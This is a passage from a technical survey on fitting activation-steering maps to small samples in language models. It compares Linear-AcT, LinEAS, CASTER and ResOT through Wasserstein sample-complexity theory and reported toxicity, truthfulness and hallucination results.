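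The task is also narrower than reducing toxicity. Paraphrases of one sentence probably vary in far fewer ways than toxic comments do, and SAKE applies the map only to prompts close to those used for fitting. The result is good evidence that covariance information can help within a narrow set of prompts, but little evidence of how a map fitted to 100 toxic comments would affect toxic text in general. *Scalpel* (2026) also uses covariances, mapping between Gaussian components of the two distributions to reduce hallucination in vision-language models.

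### Switching to a diagonal map

A team can also use the sample size to decide whether to fit a full matrix. Khazem and Mohamed Serouis (2026) do this in *Adapting Without Gradients* for image classifiers that receive a new kind of input after training, such as blurred or noisy photographs. Their method, CASTER, leaves the network unchanged. It adjusts stored statistics of the training features to match each incoming batch of B images, then uses the adjusted statistics to classify the batch.

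CASTER first keeps only k directions that separate the classes well, with k at most B − 1. It then chooses between two maps:

- If B is at least 2k, it fits a full k × k matrix.
- If B is below 2k, it replaces both covariance matrices with their diagonals, so the map rescales each of the k coordinates separately.

A full map in k directions needs more texts than a diagonal one because its number of parameters grows as k², but only as k for the diagonal map. As a rule of thumb, a full map needs at least twice as many texts per side as directions. For all the activation coordinates, that would be 8,192 texts per side in Llama-3-8B and 4,608 in Gemma-2-2B. With 32 texts per side, the rule would allow a full map in at most 16 directions.

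Even this threshold is probably too lenient for steering. CASTER maps from the training data to the new batch, so it inverts the covariance of a large labelled dataset and doesn't need to invert the covariance of the small batch. A steering team, however, has to invert the covariance of its small source sample. CASTER also adds a constant to the eigenvalues and uses the simpler whiten-and-multiply map, which is not the optimal transport map in general.

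The switch does not make small batches safe. On ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs with 1,000 classes, applying the map to every batch of 64 images lowered accuracy by 21.2 percentage points. Khazem and Mohamed Serouis therefore added a check that keeps the original model's prediction when the mismatch remaining between class averages is too large relative to the distance between the closest classes. Across all their evaluations, the check changed CASTER's average effect from a loss of 3.35 points to a gain of 1.69. It caught the batches that the map would have harmed severely, but it could not predict which of the remaining batches would benefit most.

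## Matching one coordinate at a time

Estimating a full affine map takes so many texts mainly because it requires the covariance of every pair of coordinates. If we ignore the pairs and fit a separate map to each of the 4,096 coordinates, each map is a one-dimensional problem that needs few samples. The Apple methods Linear-AcT and LinEAS both do this.

### Quantile maps

In one dimension, the optimal map keeps points in order. Take two source values a < a′ and two target values b < b′. Sending a to b′ and a′ to b costs more than the uncrossed pairing, and the difference in squared distance is

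$$(a-b')^2+(a'-b)^2-(a-b)^2-(a'-b')^2=2(a'-a)(b'-b)>0 .$$

Uncrossing a pair therefore always lowers the total. The matching with the lowest total pairs the smallest source value with the smallest target value, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on, so finding it only requires sorting the two samples.

For full distributions, quantiles replace ranks. Let F(a) be the share of the source below a, and let G⁻¹(u) be the value that has a share u of the target below it. The optimal map is T(a) = G⁻¹(F(a)), so a value above 90% of the source goes to the value above 90% of the target. (No single value may have positive probability in the source, because the map might then have to send it to several places at once.)

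The error in estimating a one-dimensional distribution falls quickly as the number of samples grows. *Statistical, Robustness, and Computational Guarantees for Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (Nietert, Sadhu and colleagues, 2022) proves this for log-concave distributions, which have a single peak and tails no heavier than exponential. The average W1 distance between n samples and their distribution is at most a constant times σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation. W2 has the same bound with an extra factor of √(log n). Halving either error takes roughly four times as many texts.

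Without a condition of this kind, W2 can converge more slowly. Suppose half of a distribution sits at 0 and half at 1. In a sample of 32, the share at 1 typically differs from one half by about 7 percentage points, and matching the distribution requires moving that difference a distance of 1. The average squared W2 is therefore about 0.07, and W2 is about 0.27. The difference shrinks as n^(−1/2), so W2 shrinks as n^(−1/4), and halving W2 takes 16 times as many samples. *Minimax Confidence Intervals for the Sliced Wasserstein Distance* (2019) shows that n^(−1/4) is the slowest possible rate for W2 if the tails are not too heavy. Most of Gemma-2-2B's coordinates have a single peak, which makes the faster rate plausible for them.

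### Linear-AcT

A quantile map is a curve, and storing one for every coordinate of every layer would take a lot of memory. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues at Apple replace each curve with a straight line. Linear-AcT works as follows:

1. Take one coordinate in the first layer to edit. Sort its n source values into a₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ a₍ₙ₎ and its n target values into b₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ b₍ₙ₎.
2. Fit a line to the pairs (a₍ᵢ₎, b₍ᵢ₎) by least squares. With m_a and m_b as the two sample means, the scale ω and shift β are

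$$\omega=\frac{\sum_i (a_{(i)}-m_a)(b_{(i)}-m_b)}{\sum_i (a_{(i)}-m_a)^2},\qquad \beta=m_b-\omega m_a .$$

3. When the aim is to remove a behaviour, record the smallest and largest source values, and leave any new value outside this range unchanged.
4. Do the same for every other coordinate in the layer. Then run the texts through the model again with these edits in place, and fit the next layer to the activations that result.

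For example, suppose the source values are 3, 0 and 6 and the target values are 5, 4 and 9. Sorting gives the pairs (0, 4), (3, 5) and (6, 9). The means are 3 and 6, so ω = 15/18, or about 0.83, and β = 3.5. The map sends 0, 3 and 6 to 3.5, 6 and 8.5.

The Gaussian formula from the introduction would set the scale to the ratio of the standard deviations, about 0.88. Linear-AcT's ω equals that ratio times the correlation between the sorted lists, so it is never larger than the ratio. For 32 Gaussian values per side, this correlation averages about 0.97, which makes the edited activations slightly less spread out than the target sample. Sorting also guarantees that ω is never negative.

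The range rule protects against extrapolation, since a few hundred texts give little information about the tails. A new value falls outside the range of n earlier ones with probability 2/(n + 1), so with 32 texts the rule affects about 6% of coordinates, or 140 of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304. The true number is probably higher, because single tokens vary more than the text averages used for fitting. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues tried ranges from the middle fifth of the source values up to the whole real line. Of the ranges that raised perplexity by less than 1 point, the full observed range removed the most toxicity. Editing every value raised perplexity further.

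The evidence for fitting layers in order is weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, a toxicity classifier flagged 0.56% of continuations with ordered fitting and 0.65% when all layers were fitted at once. The standard deviations over repeated runs were about 0.2 percentage points, so the difference could be noise. Five other comparisons on two models slightly favoured ordered fitting or showed almost no difference.

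The finished map takes only 0.91 MB of memory for 52 places in Gemma-2-2B. If the strength is fixed, a developer can merge the scales and shifts into the model's own weights, so the edit adds no overhead during generation.

### What the extra scale buys

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues ran their toxicity test on two models, with 1,000 prompts from a collection called RealToxicityPrompts.

| Model | Edit | Flagged as toxic | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU |
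|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 4.17% | 13.98 | 53.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Shift only | 0.54% | 14.21 | 51.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Linear-AcT | 0.56% | 14.79 | 51.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 5.80% | 9.06 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Shift only | 1.38% | 9.56 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Linear-AcT | 1.35% | 9.56 | 64.5 |

Linear-AcT reduced toxicity 7.5-fold on Gemma-2-2B and 4.3-fold on Llama-3-8B, while slightly worsening perplexity and MMLU scores. A constant shift reduced toxicity just as much and lowered MMLU scores slightly less. These results give no sign that matching the spread of each coordinate helps reduce toxicity.

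The scale helped more on other tasks. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the unedited Gemma-2-2B chose the correct answer 21.1% of the time. The shift raised this to 25.1% and Linear-AcT to 26.0%. The gap between the two edits was only 0.3 points on Llama-3-8B.

The clearest difference came when Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B towards topics. Linear-AcT worked best at a strength of about 1 (the full map), and at that strength a judge model found the topic in 87% of the generated sentences (the median across topics). The shift worked best at about 2.5, so a user who relied on the default strength would have steered too weakly. This suggests that the scale matters most when the target is much narrower than the source, as when the target is sentences about football and the source is sentences in general.

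### Training all the layers together

Linear-AcT fits each layer without considering what the edit does to later ones. LinEAS keeps the same family of maps but trains every scale and shift in the model at once. It runs the unwanted texts through the edited model and the wanted texts through the original model. At each edited layer, it then computes

$$\Delta=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{d}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(u_{(i),j}-v_{(i),j}\right)^2 ,$$

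where u₍ᵢ₎,ⱼ is the i-th smallest value of coordinate j among the edited source activations, and v₍ᵢ₎,ⱼ is the same for the target. This is the sum of the squared W2 distances of the separate coordinates. LinEAS adds up Δ over all layers and lowers the total by gradient descent, so an edit in layer 1 can adapt to its effects in layer 20.

A loss based on the full d-dimensional distance would capture more but be much noisier. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports that summing one-dimensional distances gives a more robust loss and better steering than Sinkhorn divergences, which compare whole activations.

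Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues trained LinEAS for 1,000 steps on their 32 texts per side, fitted Linear-AcT to the same texts, and measured the share of flagged continuations on RealToxicityPrompts.

| Model | No edit | Linear-AcT | LinEAS | MMLU, no edit | MMLU, LinEAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 3.00% | 1.50% | 1.07% | 60.95 | 59.97 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.00% | 1.60% | 0.73% | 53.03 | 52.22 |
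| DeepSeek-7B | 4.30% | 2.23% | 2.30% | 48.31 | 48.13 |
| Qwen-7B | 3.92% | 2.25% | 1.88% | 74.26 | 73.56 |

LinEAS did better on three models and no better on DeepSeek-7B. The pattern was the same on a harder set of prompts, Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET). The largest gain was again on Gemma-2-2B, from 7.76% with Linear-AcT to 4.02% with LinEAS. Joint training may not explain all of that gain. Each method edited the kind of layer that worked best for it, and on Gemma-2-2B this gave LinEAS twice as many scales and shifts as Linear-AcT.

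As a demanding comparison, the team also fine-tuned each model by reinforcement learning, with the toxicity classifier as the reward. LinEAS, which was trained without the classifier, matched reinforcement learning on Qwen-1.5B and slightly beat it on Gemma-2-2B, but did worse on the two larger models. Training LinEAS took 564 seconds, compared with 16 for Linear-AcT and 5,940 for reinforcement learning.

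Gradient descent can overfit such a small sample. On Qwen-7B, 100 steps barely reduced toxicity, while 10,000 steps gradually damaged the model's general abilities. With a penalty that pulls the scales towards 1 and the shifts towards 0, LinEAS edited only about 1% of Qwen-7B's coordinates and removed as much toxicity as before, and both perplexity and MMLU improved.

Another way to limit damage is to change activations from wanted text less. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adds a small classifier to each LinEAS map that sets the strength separately for each activation. When trained on the distributional loss alone, the classifier learned to set the strength near 1 for everything. Adding a second loss that penalises any change to activations from wanted text fixed this. The second loss is easy to estimate because it compares each edited activation with its original value instead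 of comparing distributions.

### Errors still add up over coordinates

Each coordinate is easy to estimate on its own, but the model receives all of them together, and their expected squared errors add up even if the coordinates are correlated.

In the running Gaussian example, a fitted scale and shift has a squared error of about 3/n per coordinate, with 2/n from the two means and 1/n from the ratio of spreads. The total is 12,288/n, or 384 with 32 texts per side, compared with 256 for the fitted shift and 100 for no edit. The scale and shift needs about 123 texts per side to do better than no edit, while the shift alone needs 82 and a full affine map needs 80,000.

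Adding coordinates does not change which of the two simple maps is better if all coordinates behave alike. In the one-dimensional example where the target's standard deviation was 1.1, the scale became worthwhile at about 142 texts. With 4,096 such coordinates, the error the scale removes and the error it adds are both 4,096 times larger, so the scale still becomes worthwhile at about 142 texts.

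The worst coordinates can be far off even when the typical one is accurate. With 32 texts, a sample mean has a standard error of 0.18 standard deviations, but the largest error among 4,096 independent coordinate means is usually about 0.7 standard deviations. Reducing that largest error to 0.1 takes about 1,500 texts. The largest error grows very slowly with dimension, and going from 4,096 to 16,384 coordinates raises it by less than 10%.

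This explains when a sparse edit like the one LinEAS learned can work. The difference between two sample means is noisier than either mean, so even with no true shift, the largest of the 4,096 estimated differences would be about 0.95. If a shift of length 10 is spread evenly over all coordinates, each moves by only 0.16, and no method could pick out the ones that matter. If 41 coordinates carry the whole shift, each moves by about 1.6, and nearly all of them stand out from the noise. Editing only those 41 would reduce the squared error from 384 to about 4.

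Lower estimation error does not always change behaviour much. *Steering by Influence* compares maps fitted to 32 and to 1,024 examples per side on TruthfulQA, an increase that should in theory cut the squared estimation error 32-fold. With Linear-AcT, the share of questions answered correctly rose only from 24.5% to 25.6% on Gemma-2-2B and from 27.4% to 28.4% on Llama-3.2-3B. With LinEAS, the share hardly changed. The test has 817 questions, so each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, and even the larger gains could be due to chance.

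### What separate maps cannot see

The four-point example in the introduction showed that separate maps for each coordinate do not account for differences in correlation, and a Gaussian version shows how large the resulting error can be. The source and target are two-dimensional Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1 in each coordinate, but the correlation is 0.9 in the source and −0.9 in the target. The coordinate-wise optimal map again leaves every activation unchanged.

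The distributions are nevertheless far apart. The source has variance 1.9 along the diagonal direction (1, 1) and 0.1 along (1, −1), and the target has these the other way round. Since the two covariance matrices share these principal directions, we can compare the standard deviations direction by direction:

$$W_2^2=2\left(\sqrt{1.9}-\sqrt{0.1}\right)^2\approx 2.26,\qquad W_2\approx 1.5 .$$

This is approximation error, so more texts will not reduce it. It also grows with the number of coordinates. If 4,096 coordinates formed 2,048 independent pairs of this kind, W2 would be about 68, and Linear-AcT would still do nothing. A full affine map would correct the difference, given enough texts to estimate it.

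A different coordinate-wise map does reproduce the target exactly: changing the sign of the second coordinate turns the correlation of 0.9 into −0.9. However, this moves activations by an average squared distance of 4 instead of 2.26. Linear-AcT can't produce this map because its scales are never negative. The map also works only because the target has the same correlation with the opposite sign. Rescaling a coordinate can flip the sign of a correlation but can't change its size, so no choice of scales and shifts would match a target with uncorrelated coordinates.

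Joint training only partly solves this problem. Later layers mix coordinates, so a difference in correlation at one layer can appear as a difference in spread at a later one. LinEAS's loss would measure that difference, and the later layer's maps could correct the spread. But the sizes of the correlations at the original layer would not change.

### The choice of axes

The original coordinates are the worst case for Linear-AcT, but it can match the same two distributions perfectly after a 45-degree rotation. The new coordinates are the sum and the difference of the original ones, each divided by √2, and they are uncorrelated in both distributions. The optimal map multiplies the sum by 0.23 and the difference by 4.36, which is the kind of map that Linear-AcT fits.

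A coordinate-wise map relies on a suitable choice of axes, unlike a difference-of-means vector, which rotates with the axes. The map is exactly optimal if the ranks of the coordinates depend on each other in the same way for wanted and unwanted text. Independent coordinates are the simplest case, but correlated coordinates can also meet this condition.

It is unclear whether a language model's own axes are suitable. On Gemma-2-2B, Linear-AcT worked better on activations just after normalisation than on attention outputs, with 0.56% of continuations flagged against 0.90%. Better axes may not explain this, because the pure shift, which does not depend on the axes, improved even more, from 1.06% to 0.54%. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues suggest that the improvement arises because normalisation keeps activations within a reasonable range.

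### Slicing in every direction

The sliced Wasserstein distance compares the source and target along all directions instead of one set of axes. For each direction θ of length 1, we project the activations onto θ and compute the one-dimensional W2 between the projected source and target. The distance is the square root of the average squared W2 over all directions. In practice, we average over a random sample of directions.

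The sliced distance detects differences in correlation. In the two-dimensional example, it is about 0.71, whereas the sum over the coordinate axes, which LinEAS uses at each layer, is zero. Nietert and colleagues note that the sliced distance is a true metric, so it is zero only when the distributions are identical.

The sliced Wasserstein distance also avoids the exponential dependence on dimension. For log-concave distributions, Nietert and colleagues bound the average sliced W2 between a sample of size n and its distribution by a constant times √(λ log n / n), which does not include the dimension d. Here λ is the largest variance in any direction. Their bounds for contaminated data imply that if a fixed share of the texts is mislabelled, the worst-case error in the ordinary Wasserstein distance grows with √d, but the error in the sliced distance need not grow with d.

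These guarantees require independent samples, but successive tokens in a sentence depend on each other. *Dimension-free Convergence Rate in Sliced Wasserstein Distance for Empirical Measures* (2026) extends dimension-free rates to Markov processes, sequences in which each state depends only on the one before. Activations also depend on much earlier tokens, so the result may not apply to them directly.

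The sliced distance is easier to estimate partly because it shrinks real differences. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given vector. In the Gaussian example, the typical projection of a shift of length 10 is 10/√4,096, so the sliced W2 is about 0.16. With 32 texts per side, sampling error alone gives a sliced distance of about 0.39, and the shift raises it to about 0.42.

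A permutation test would still detect the shift. The squared sliced distance includes the squared gap between the sample means, divided by d, and the shift raises this term from 0.063 to 0.087. Without a shift, the term varies by only about 0.0014 between samples. *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* (2025) develops a test based on this distance.

The "max-sliced" distance is the largest one-dimensional distance over all directions, rather than the average, so it keeps the shift at its full length of 10. But it depends on the dimension again, because the maximum also picks up the direction in which the samples happen to differ most. Even with no shift, the 32-text sample means in the example are about 16 apart, so the max-sliced distance between the samples is at least that large. Nietert and colleagues' bound for this distance grows with the number of directions in which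 the data vary.

Neither version yields a map. Each direction has its own quantile map, which moves points only along that direction. For a pure shift, averaging these moves would give the right direction but only 1/4,096 of the distance. A team could train a map with the sliced distance as the loss, as LinEAS does with the coordinate axes, but would still have to choose a family of maps and estimate its parameters.

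### Weighting the examples

All these methods count every text equally, even though some toxic comments are much clearer examples than others. In October 2026, *Steering by Influence* proposed weighting the texts. For each text, the method estimates how a little more training on it would change the model's preference for completions that express the concept over neutral ones. It does this separately for each layer and converts the estimates into weights that add up to 1.

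The quantile map needs only a small change to handle weights. Suppose the source values are 1 and 3, with equal weights, and the target values are 2 and 6. If the target values also have equal weights, 1 maps to 2 and 3 maps to 6, and the fitted line is T(a) = 2a. If the target value 2 instead has weight 3/4 and 6 has weight 1/4, the lower half of the source still maps to 2, but the upper half is split equally between 2 and 6. The least-squares line is then T(a) = a + 1.

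Unequal weights raise the estimation error. If the weights w sum to 1, a weighted mean is as noisy as an ordinary mean of 1/Σw² texts, a number known as the effective sample size. In a test with 1,000 toxicity examples, the effective sample size in the middle layers was between 10 and 100, so the weighted mean had 10 to 100 times the sampling variance of an equally weighted mean of 1,000 examples.

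Even so, weighting often improved steering. With 2,000 comments per side for fitting, weighting LinEAS lowered the average toxicity of Gemma-2-2B's text, as scored by a judge model, from 0.095 to 0.018, while MMLU stayed at 52.0%. On Llama-3.2-3B, the score fell from 0.101 to 0.052 with no loss on MMLU. On RealToxicityPrompts, both models improved by less than one percentage point, which is within the likely sampling error.

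Weighting Linear-AcT was riskier. On the TET prompts, it lowered the share of Gemma-2-2B's continuations that the judge classified as toxic from 9.8% to 5.9%, but MMLU dropped from 52.4% to 43.8%. On Llama-3.2-3B, the toxic share on TET barely changed, while MMLU fell from 51.7% to 27.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The improvements are consistent with the sampling theory, because weighting changes the distribution the map is fitted to. A map fitted to a more relevant distribution can steer better even if the estimate is noisier. However, adding examples did not reliably help the weighted maps. With weighted Linear-AcT, Gemma-2-2B answered 27.8% of TruthfulQA questions correctly using 32 examples per side and 25.5% using 1,024. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share fell from 30.1% to 26.4%. This is possibly because a larger sample contains more extreme scores, so a few examples can get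 most of the weight.

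## Restricting the map to a few directions

Estimation error adds up over coordinates, so even simple maps do badly when they are fitted to a few dozen texts and edit all 4,096 coordinates. One remedy is to edit activations only within a subspace of k directions and leave the rest unchanged. In the running Gaussian example with 32 texts per side, the fitted shift has a squared error of 256. If we knew in advance that the true shift lay in a particular subspace of 32 directions, fitting it there would reduce the squared error to 2 × 32/32 = 2.

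Two different assumptions go by the name "low-dimensional":

- The activations lie near a low-dimensional set, such as a curved surface.
- The source and target distributions differ only within a k-dimensional subspace, although activations may vary in every direction.

Two distributions can differ in only a few directions without the data being low-dimensional, and the reverse is also possible. In the Gaussian example, the distributions differ along a single direction, so k = 1, but the activations fill all 4,096 dimensions. A curve is one-dimensional but can wind through all 4,096 coordinates, so two distributions on it can differ in every direction.

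### Activations near a low-dimensional set

The intrinsic dimension D of a set is roughly the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. Weed and Bach measure it by counting the balls needed to cover the set. Halving the balls' diameter multiplies that count by about 2 for a curve, 4 for a surface and 2ᴰ in general, regardless of the dimension of the surrounding space.

If a distribution has a density on a smooth, bounded surface of dimension D > 2, the average W1 distance between a sample of n points and the distribution provably falls essentially as n^(−1/D), and no faster. D replaces d in the rate because, in the earlier cube-cutting argument, a small cube that contains none of the distribution adds nothing to the error.

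Real activations would at best lie near such a surface, a case Weed and Bach also cover. If every activation is within a distance ε of the surface, measured as a fraction of the whole set's diameter, the fast rate lasts until n reaches (3ε)^(−D). With D = 20, that is about 27,000 texts for ε = 0.2 and 315 for ε = 0.25. The fast rate can therefore hold at typical steering sample sizes even when the activations lie quite far from the surface.

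The constants are large, however. With D = 20, the bound on the average W1 distance is about 54·n^(−1/20) times the diameter, which is smaller than the diameter only for n above 10³⁴.

### Measurements of intrinsic dimension

Most estimates of D for language models come from distances between neighbouring activations. The TwoNN estimator compares each activation's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, r₁ and r₂. In D dimensions the number of points within a radius r grows as rᴰ, so when D is large the second neighbour is barely farther than the first. The average of log(r₂/r₁) is 1/D, or 0.05 for D = 20.

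Recent estimates of intrinsic dimension in language models are far below the number of coordinates. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models with between 768 and 2,048 coordinates. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports values mostly between 5 and 38 in models with up to 4,096 coordinates. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reports estimates orders of magnitude below the number of coordinates in models with more than 3,500, with a peak in the middle layers.

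If we take these numbers at face value, the prospects for estimating a map of unknown form are much better but still poor. The table assumes that the W1 error falls as n^(−1/D) and that the squared error of the matching falls as n^(−2/D), which requires the regularity conditions of the stability theorem.

| Intrinsic dimension | Factor on n to halve the W1 error | Factor on n to halve the squared matching error | Fall in squared matching error from 32 to 1,024 texts |
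|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 5.7 | 75% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 50% |
| 20 | 1 million | 1,024 | 29% |
| 38 | 3 × 10¹¹ | 520,000 | 17% |

A few dozen points are sparse in 20 dimensions. If activations follow a standard Gaussian, a new activation's squared distance from the mean averages 20. Its squared distance from the nearest of 32 sampled activations averages about 21, so the mean approximates it slightly better than the nearest sample does. With 1,024 samples, the average squared distance to the nearest one falls to about 13, but a nearest-neighbour map would still be very inaccurate.

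There are also good reasons to doubt the estimates. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that common estimators underestimate the true dimension, and that the error grows sharply as the true dimension rises. They also prove that the true dimension can't increase from one layer to the next, because each layer stretches distances by at most a bounded factor. Yet the estimates increase in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, so they must reflect something other than the true dimension. Schulte and Rügamer find that the estimates rise and fall with how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions.

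Strictly speaking, the intrinsic dimension of these activations is zero. A vocabulary is finite, so there are only countably many texts and activations, and isolated points have dimension zero. This doesn't help a steering team, because the dimension only appears to be zero at scales far finer than a few hundred texts can resolve. At those sample sizes, the relevant quantity is the number of fairly large balls needed to cover the activations.

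Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) showed in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* that the estimate also changes with scale in Qwen3-8B and seven other models. They took 10,000 last-token activations at a time and varied how many different nouns the texts ended with, from 1 to 10,000. Their estimator compares the distance to the k-th neighbour with the distance to the k/2-th. When each noun appears many more than k times, nearly all of an activation's neighbours share its noun, and the estimate reflects how context changes the activation of one word. When each noun appears fewer than k/2 times, the estimate reflects differences between words and is higher. The switch begins when each noun appears k times, as a simple count of neighbours predicts.

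A few hundred toxic comments will mostly end in different words, so the higher estimates probably apply to last-token activations. The numbers don't apply directly to activations averaged over a whole text, which most steering methods use.

Even a reliably low D would not make the simpler maps much easier to estimate. The error of a difference-of-means vector depends on the total variance, and a curved surface of dimension 20 can have variance in thousands of linear directions. Fitting an affine map would still require estimating the covariance across all of them.

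Compressing a model's own computations is another way to see how much it depends on its full width. Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, fine-tuned safety-trained models with projections to fewer dimensions and found that the compressed models were harder to steer away from safe behaviour. However, a version with random projections in the attention layers evidently lost dimensions it needed, because it could no longer answer many prompts from summarisation, database and mathematics datasets that differed from its fine-tuning data.

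### When the distributions differ in only a few directions

Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2019), in *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model*, formalise the assumption that source and target activations differ only in a few directions. A source activation is X + Z and a target activation is Y + Z. X and Y lie in an unknown subspace U of dimension k and can have any distributions. Z is perpendicular to U, independent of X and Y, and has the same distribution for source and target. The optimal map then changes only the part of an activation that lies in U.

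The independence condition is strong. Suppose toxicity moves activations further in political comments than in comments about cooking, and topic varies outside U. Then the part inside U depends on the part outside, and the model does not hold.

To estimate the distance, Niles-Weed and Rigollet project both samples onto every possible k-dimensional subspace, compute the Wasserstein distance in each, and take the largest. (With k = 1, this is the max-sliced distance.) If the tails are roughly Gaussian and k is at least 5, the average error for W2 is at most

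$$c_k\,\sigma\left(n^{-1/k}+\sqrt{\frac{d\log n}{n}}\right),$$

where σ measures the spread and c_k depends only on k. For k below 4, n^(−1/4) replaces n^(−1/k).

The term n^(−1/k) is the error we would expect if the data had only k dimensions. The other term is the error added by searching for U. In any one fixed subspace, the estimated distance fluctuates by about σ/√n. The number of noticeably different subspaces grows exponentially with d, and the largest fluctuation among them grows with the square root of that exponent.

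Even with k = 1, no estimator can avoid an error of order σ√(d/n) from having to search for the direction. Niles-Weed and Rigollet prove this by comparing a standard Gaussian with one that has a little extra variance β along an unknown direction. No test can reliably tell them apart when β is below about √(d/n), although the distance between them is of order β. With d = 4,096, √(d/n) is about 11 for 32 texts and reaches 1 only at 4,096 texts. This is far milder than the n^(−1/d) rate, since doubling d only requires doubling n to keep the error the same. But a few hundred texts are still too few unless the difference between the distributions is large.

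The model does not have to hold exactly. If Z has slightly different distributions in the source and the target, the error grows by at most the Wasserstein distance between those two distributions.

There is also no obvious way to search all the subspaces quickly, and Niles-Weed and Rigollet give evidence that no efficient method exists. They consider algorithms that never see individual samples and can only query the average of a chosen function, with each answer about as accurate as t samples would give. Even with k = 1, such an algorithm needs at least 2^(cd) queries with t = 2^(cd) to estimate W1 to within order 1/√d, for some positive constant c. Most standard machine-learning methods can be rewritten in this form, but not every algorithm can, so the question is still open.

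This result concerns the worst case. The difficult differences must barely affect means and covariances, because simple averages would reveal any large difference in those. If toxicity mainly shifts the mean, subtracting one mean from the other gives its direction, and the only real obstacle is sampling error in the two means.

### Estimating the subspace

In practice, people often choose the subspace by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions with the most variance. These directions are eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, so a team has to estimate them from a sample covariance Σ̂ instead of the true Σ. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, bound the angle θ between the true and estimated j-th directions:

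$$\sin\theta\;\le\;\frac{2\,\|\hat\Sigma-\Sigma\|_{\mathrm{op}}}{\min(\lambda_{j-1}-\lambda_j,\;\lambda_j-\lambda_{j+1})}.$$

The numerator is twice the largest error in the estimated variance along any direction. In the denominator, λⱼ is the true variance along the j-th direction, and the minimum is the gap between λⱼ and the nearest other variance (for j = 1, this is the gap to λ₂). If two directions have nearly equal variances, a small error can mix them up. Mixing them up is harmless if we keep both. A version of the bound for whole subspaces therefore uses only the gaps between the variances we keep and those we discard.

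Suppose the data are Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction except one, which has a larger variance. The table gives the approximate cosine between that direction and the top principal direction of the sample.

| Variance of the special direction | 32 texts | 1,024 texts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | almost 0 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.98 |

With 32 texts, PCA misses a direction that has ten times the variance of any other. For a variance of 100 and 1,024 texts, the bound gives sin θ ≤ 0.45, while the actual value is about 0.20. With 32 texts, the bound exceeds 1 and so doesn't restrict θ.

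Unlabelled text is easy to collect, so a team could estimate principal directions very accurately from a large general corpus. However, PCA might discard the direction that distinguishes wanted from unwanted text. Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first reflects topic and has variance 100 in both wanted and unwanted text. The second has variance 1 in both, with mean 0 in wanted text and 3 in unwanted text. In an equal mix of the two, the variance is 100 along the first coordinate and 1 + 1.5² = 3.25 along the second. PCA with one direction keeps the first coordinate, which has 97% of the variance, and more text would not change that choice. The projected distributions are identical, so the fitted map does nothing, even though a threshold on the second coordinate would classify 93% of texts correctly.

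We could instead choose the directions along which the two samples differ most, but searching for them reintroduces estimation error. If we compare only means and keep one direction, we select the difference-of-means vector, so restricting the fitted shift to that direction changes nothing. Restricting the shift to a subspace reduces estimation error only if we choose the subspace using information that the fitting texts don't supply, such as a larger dataset or a justified assumption about where the difference lies.

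### Repairing hallucinations in a residual subspace

A method from October 2026 combines a learned subspace with the Gaussian map. Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *From Suppression to Repair*, wanted to stop vision-language models from describing objects that are not in the image. Their method, ResOT, uses 5,000 images, each with one faithful caption and one hallucinated caption, and records the activation at the end of each caption. In each of layers 16 to 31 it then works as follows:

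1. Find the top r directions of the faithful activations and the top r directions of the hallucinated ones.
2. Remove from the hallucinated directions any part that lies in the span of the faithful ones.
3. Keep the k strongest directions of what remains. These span the residual subspace.
4. Project both sets of activations onto it and fit the Gaussian map there, with a shrinkage weight of 0.05.

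During generation, ResOT edits only the part of the activation inside the residual subspace. It moves an activation further when that part looks more typical of hallucinated captions than of faithful ones, and it caps the length of the edit. Zhao and colleagues set r = k and used validation data to choose the value from 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. With k = 32, each covariance has 528 free entries, while a covariance over 4,096 coordinates has 8.4 million. In the idealised Gaussian setting, 5,000 texts per side would bring the affine map's squared error below 0.4% of the variance in the subspace.

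In a test on 500 images, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 51.4% to 29.2% for LLaVA-1.5, from 56.8% to 30.2% for mPLUG-Owl2, and from 46.2% to 39.8% for InstructBLIP. OPERA, an existing decoding method, did equally well on InstructBLIP. On a separate benchmark, the share of real objects that LLaVA-1.5 mentioned barely changed, from 48.7% to 48.2%, so the models did not improve simply by mentioning fewer objects.

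An ablation on LLaVA-1.5 separates the choice of subspace from the choice of map. BLEU-1 measures word overlap with reference captions. Nullu is an earlier method that deletes directions associated with hallucination.

| Subspace | Edit | Captions with an absent object | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 51.4% | 0.174 |
| Random | Gaussian map | 51.6% | 0.175 |
| Nullu's | Gaussian map | 42.4% | 0.168 |
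| Residual | Delete the component | 37.8% | 0.190 |
| Residual | Match means only | 32.0% | 0.214 |
| Residual | Gaussian map | 29.2% | 0.227 |

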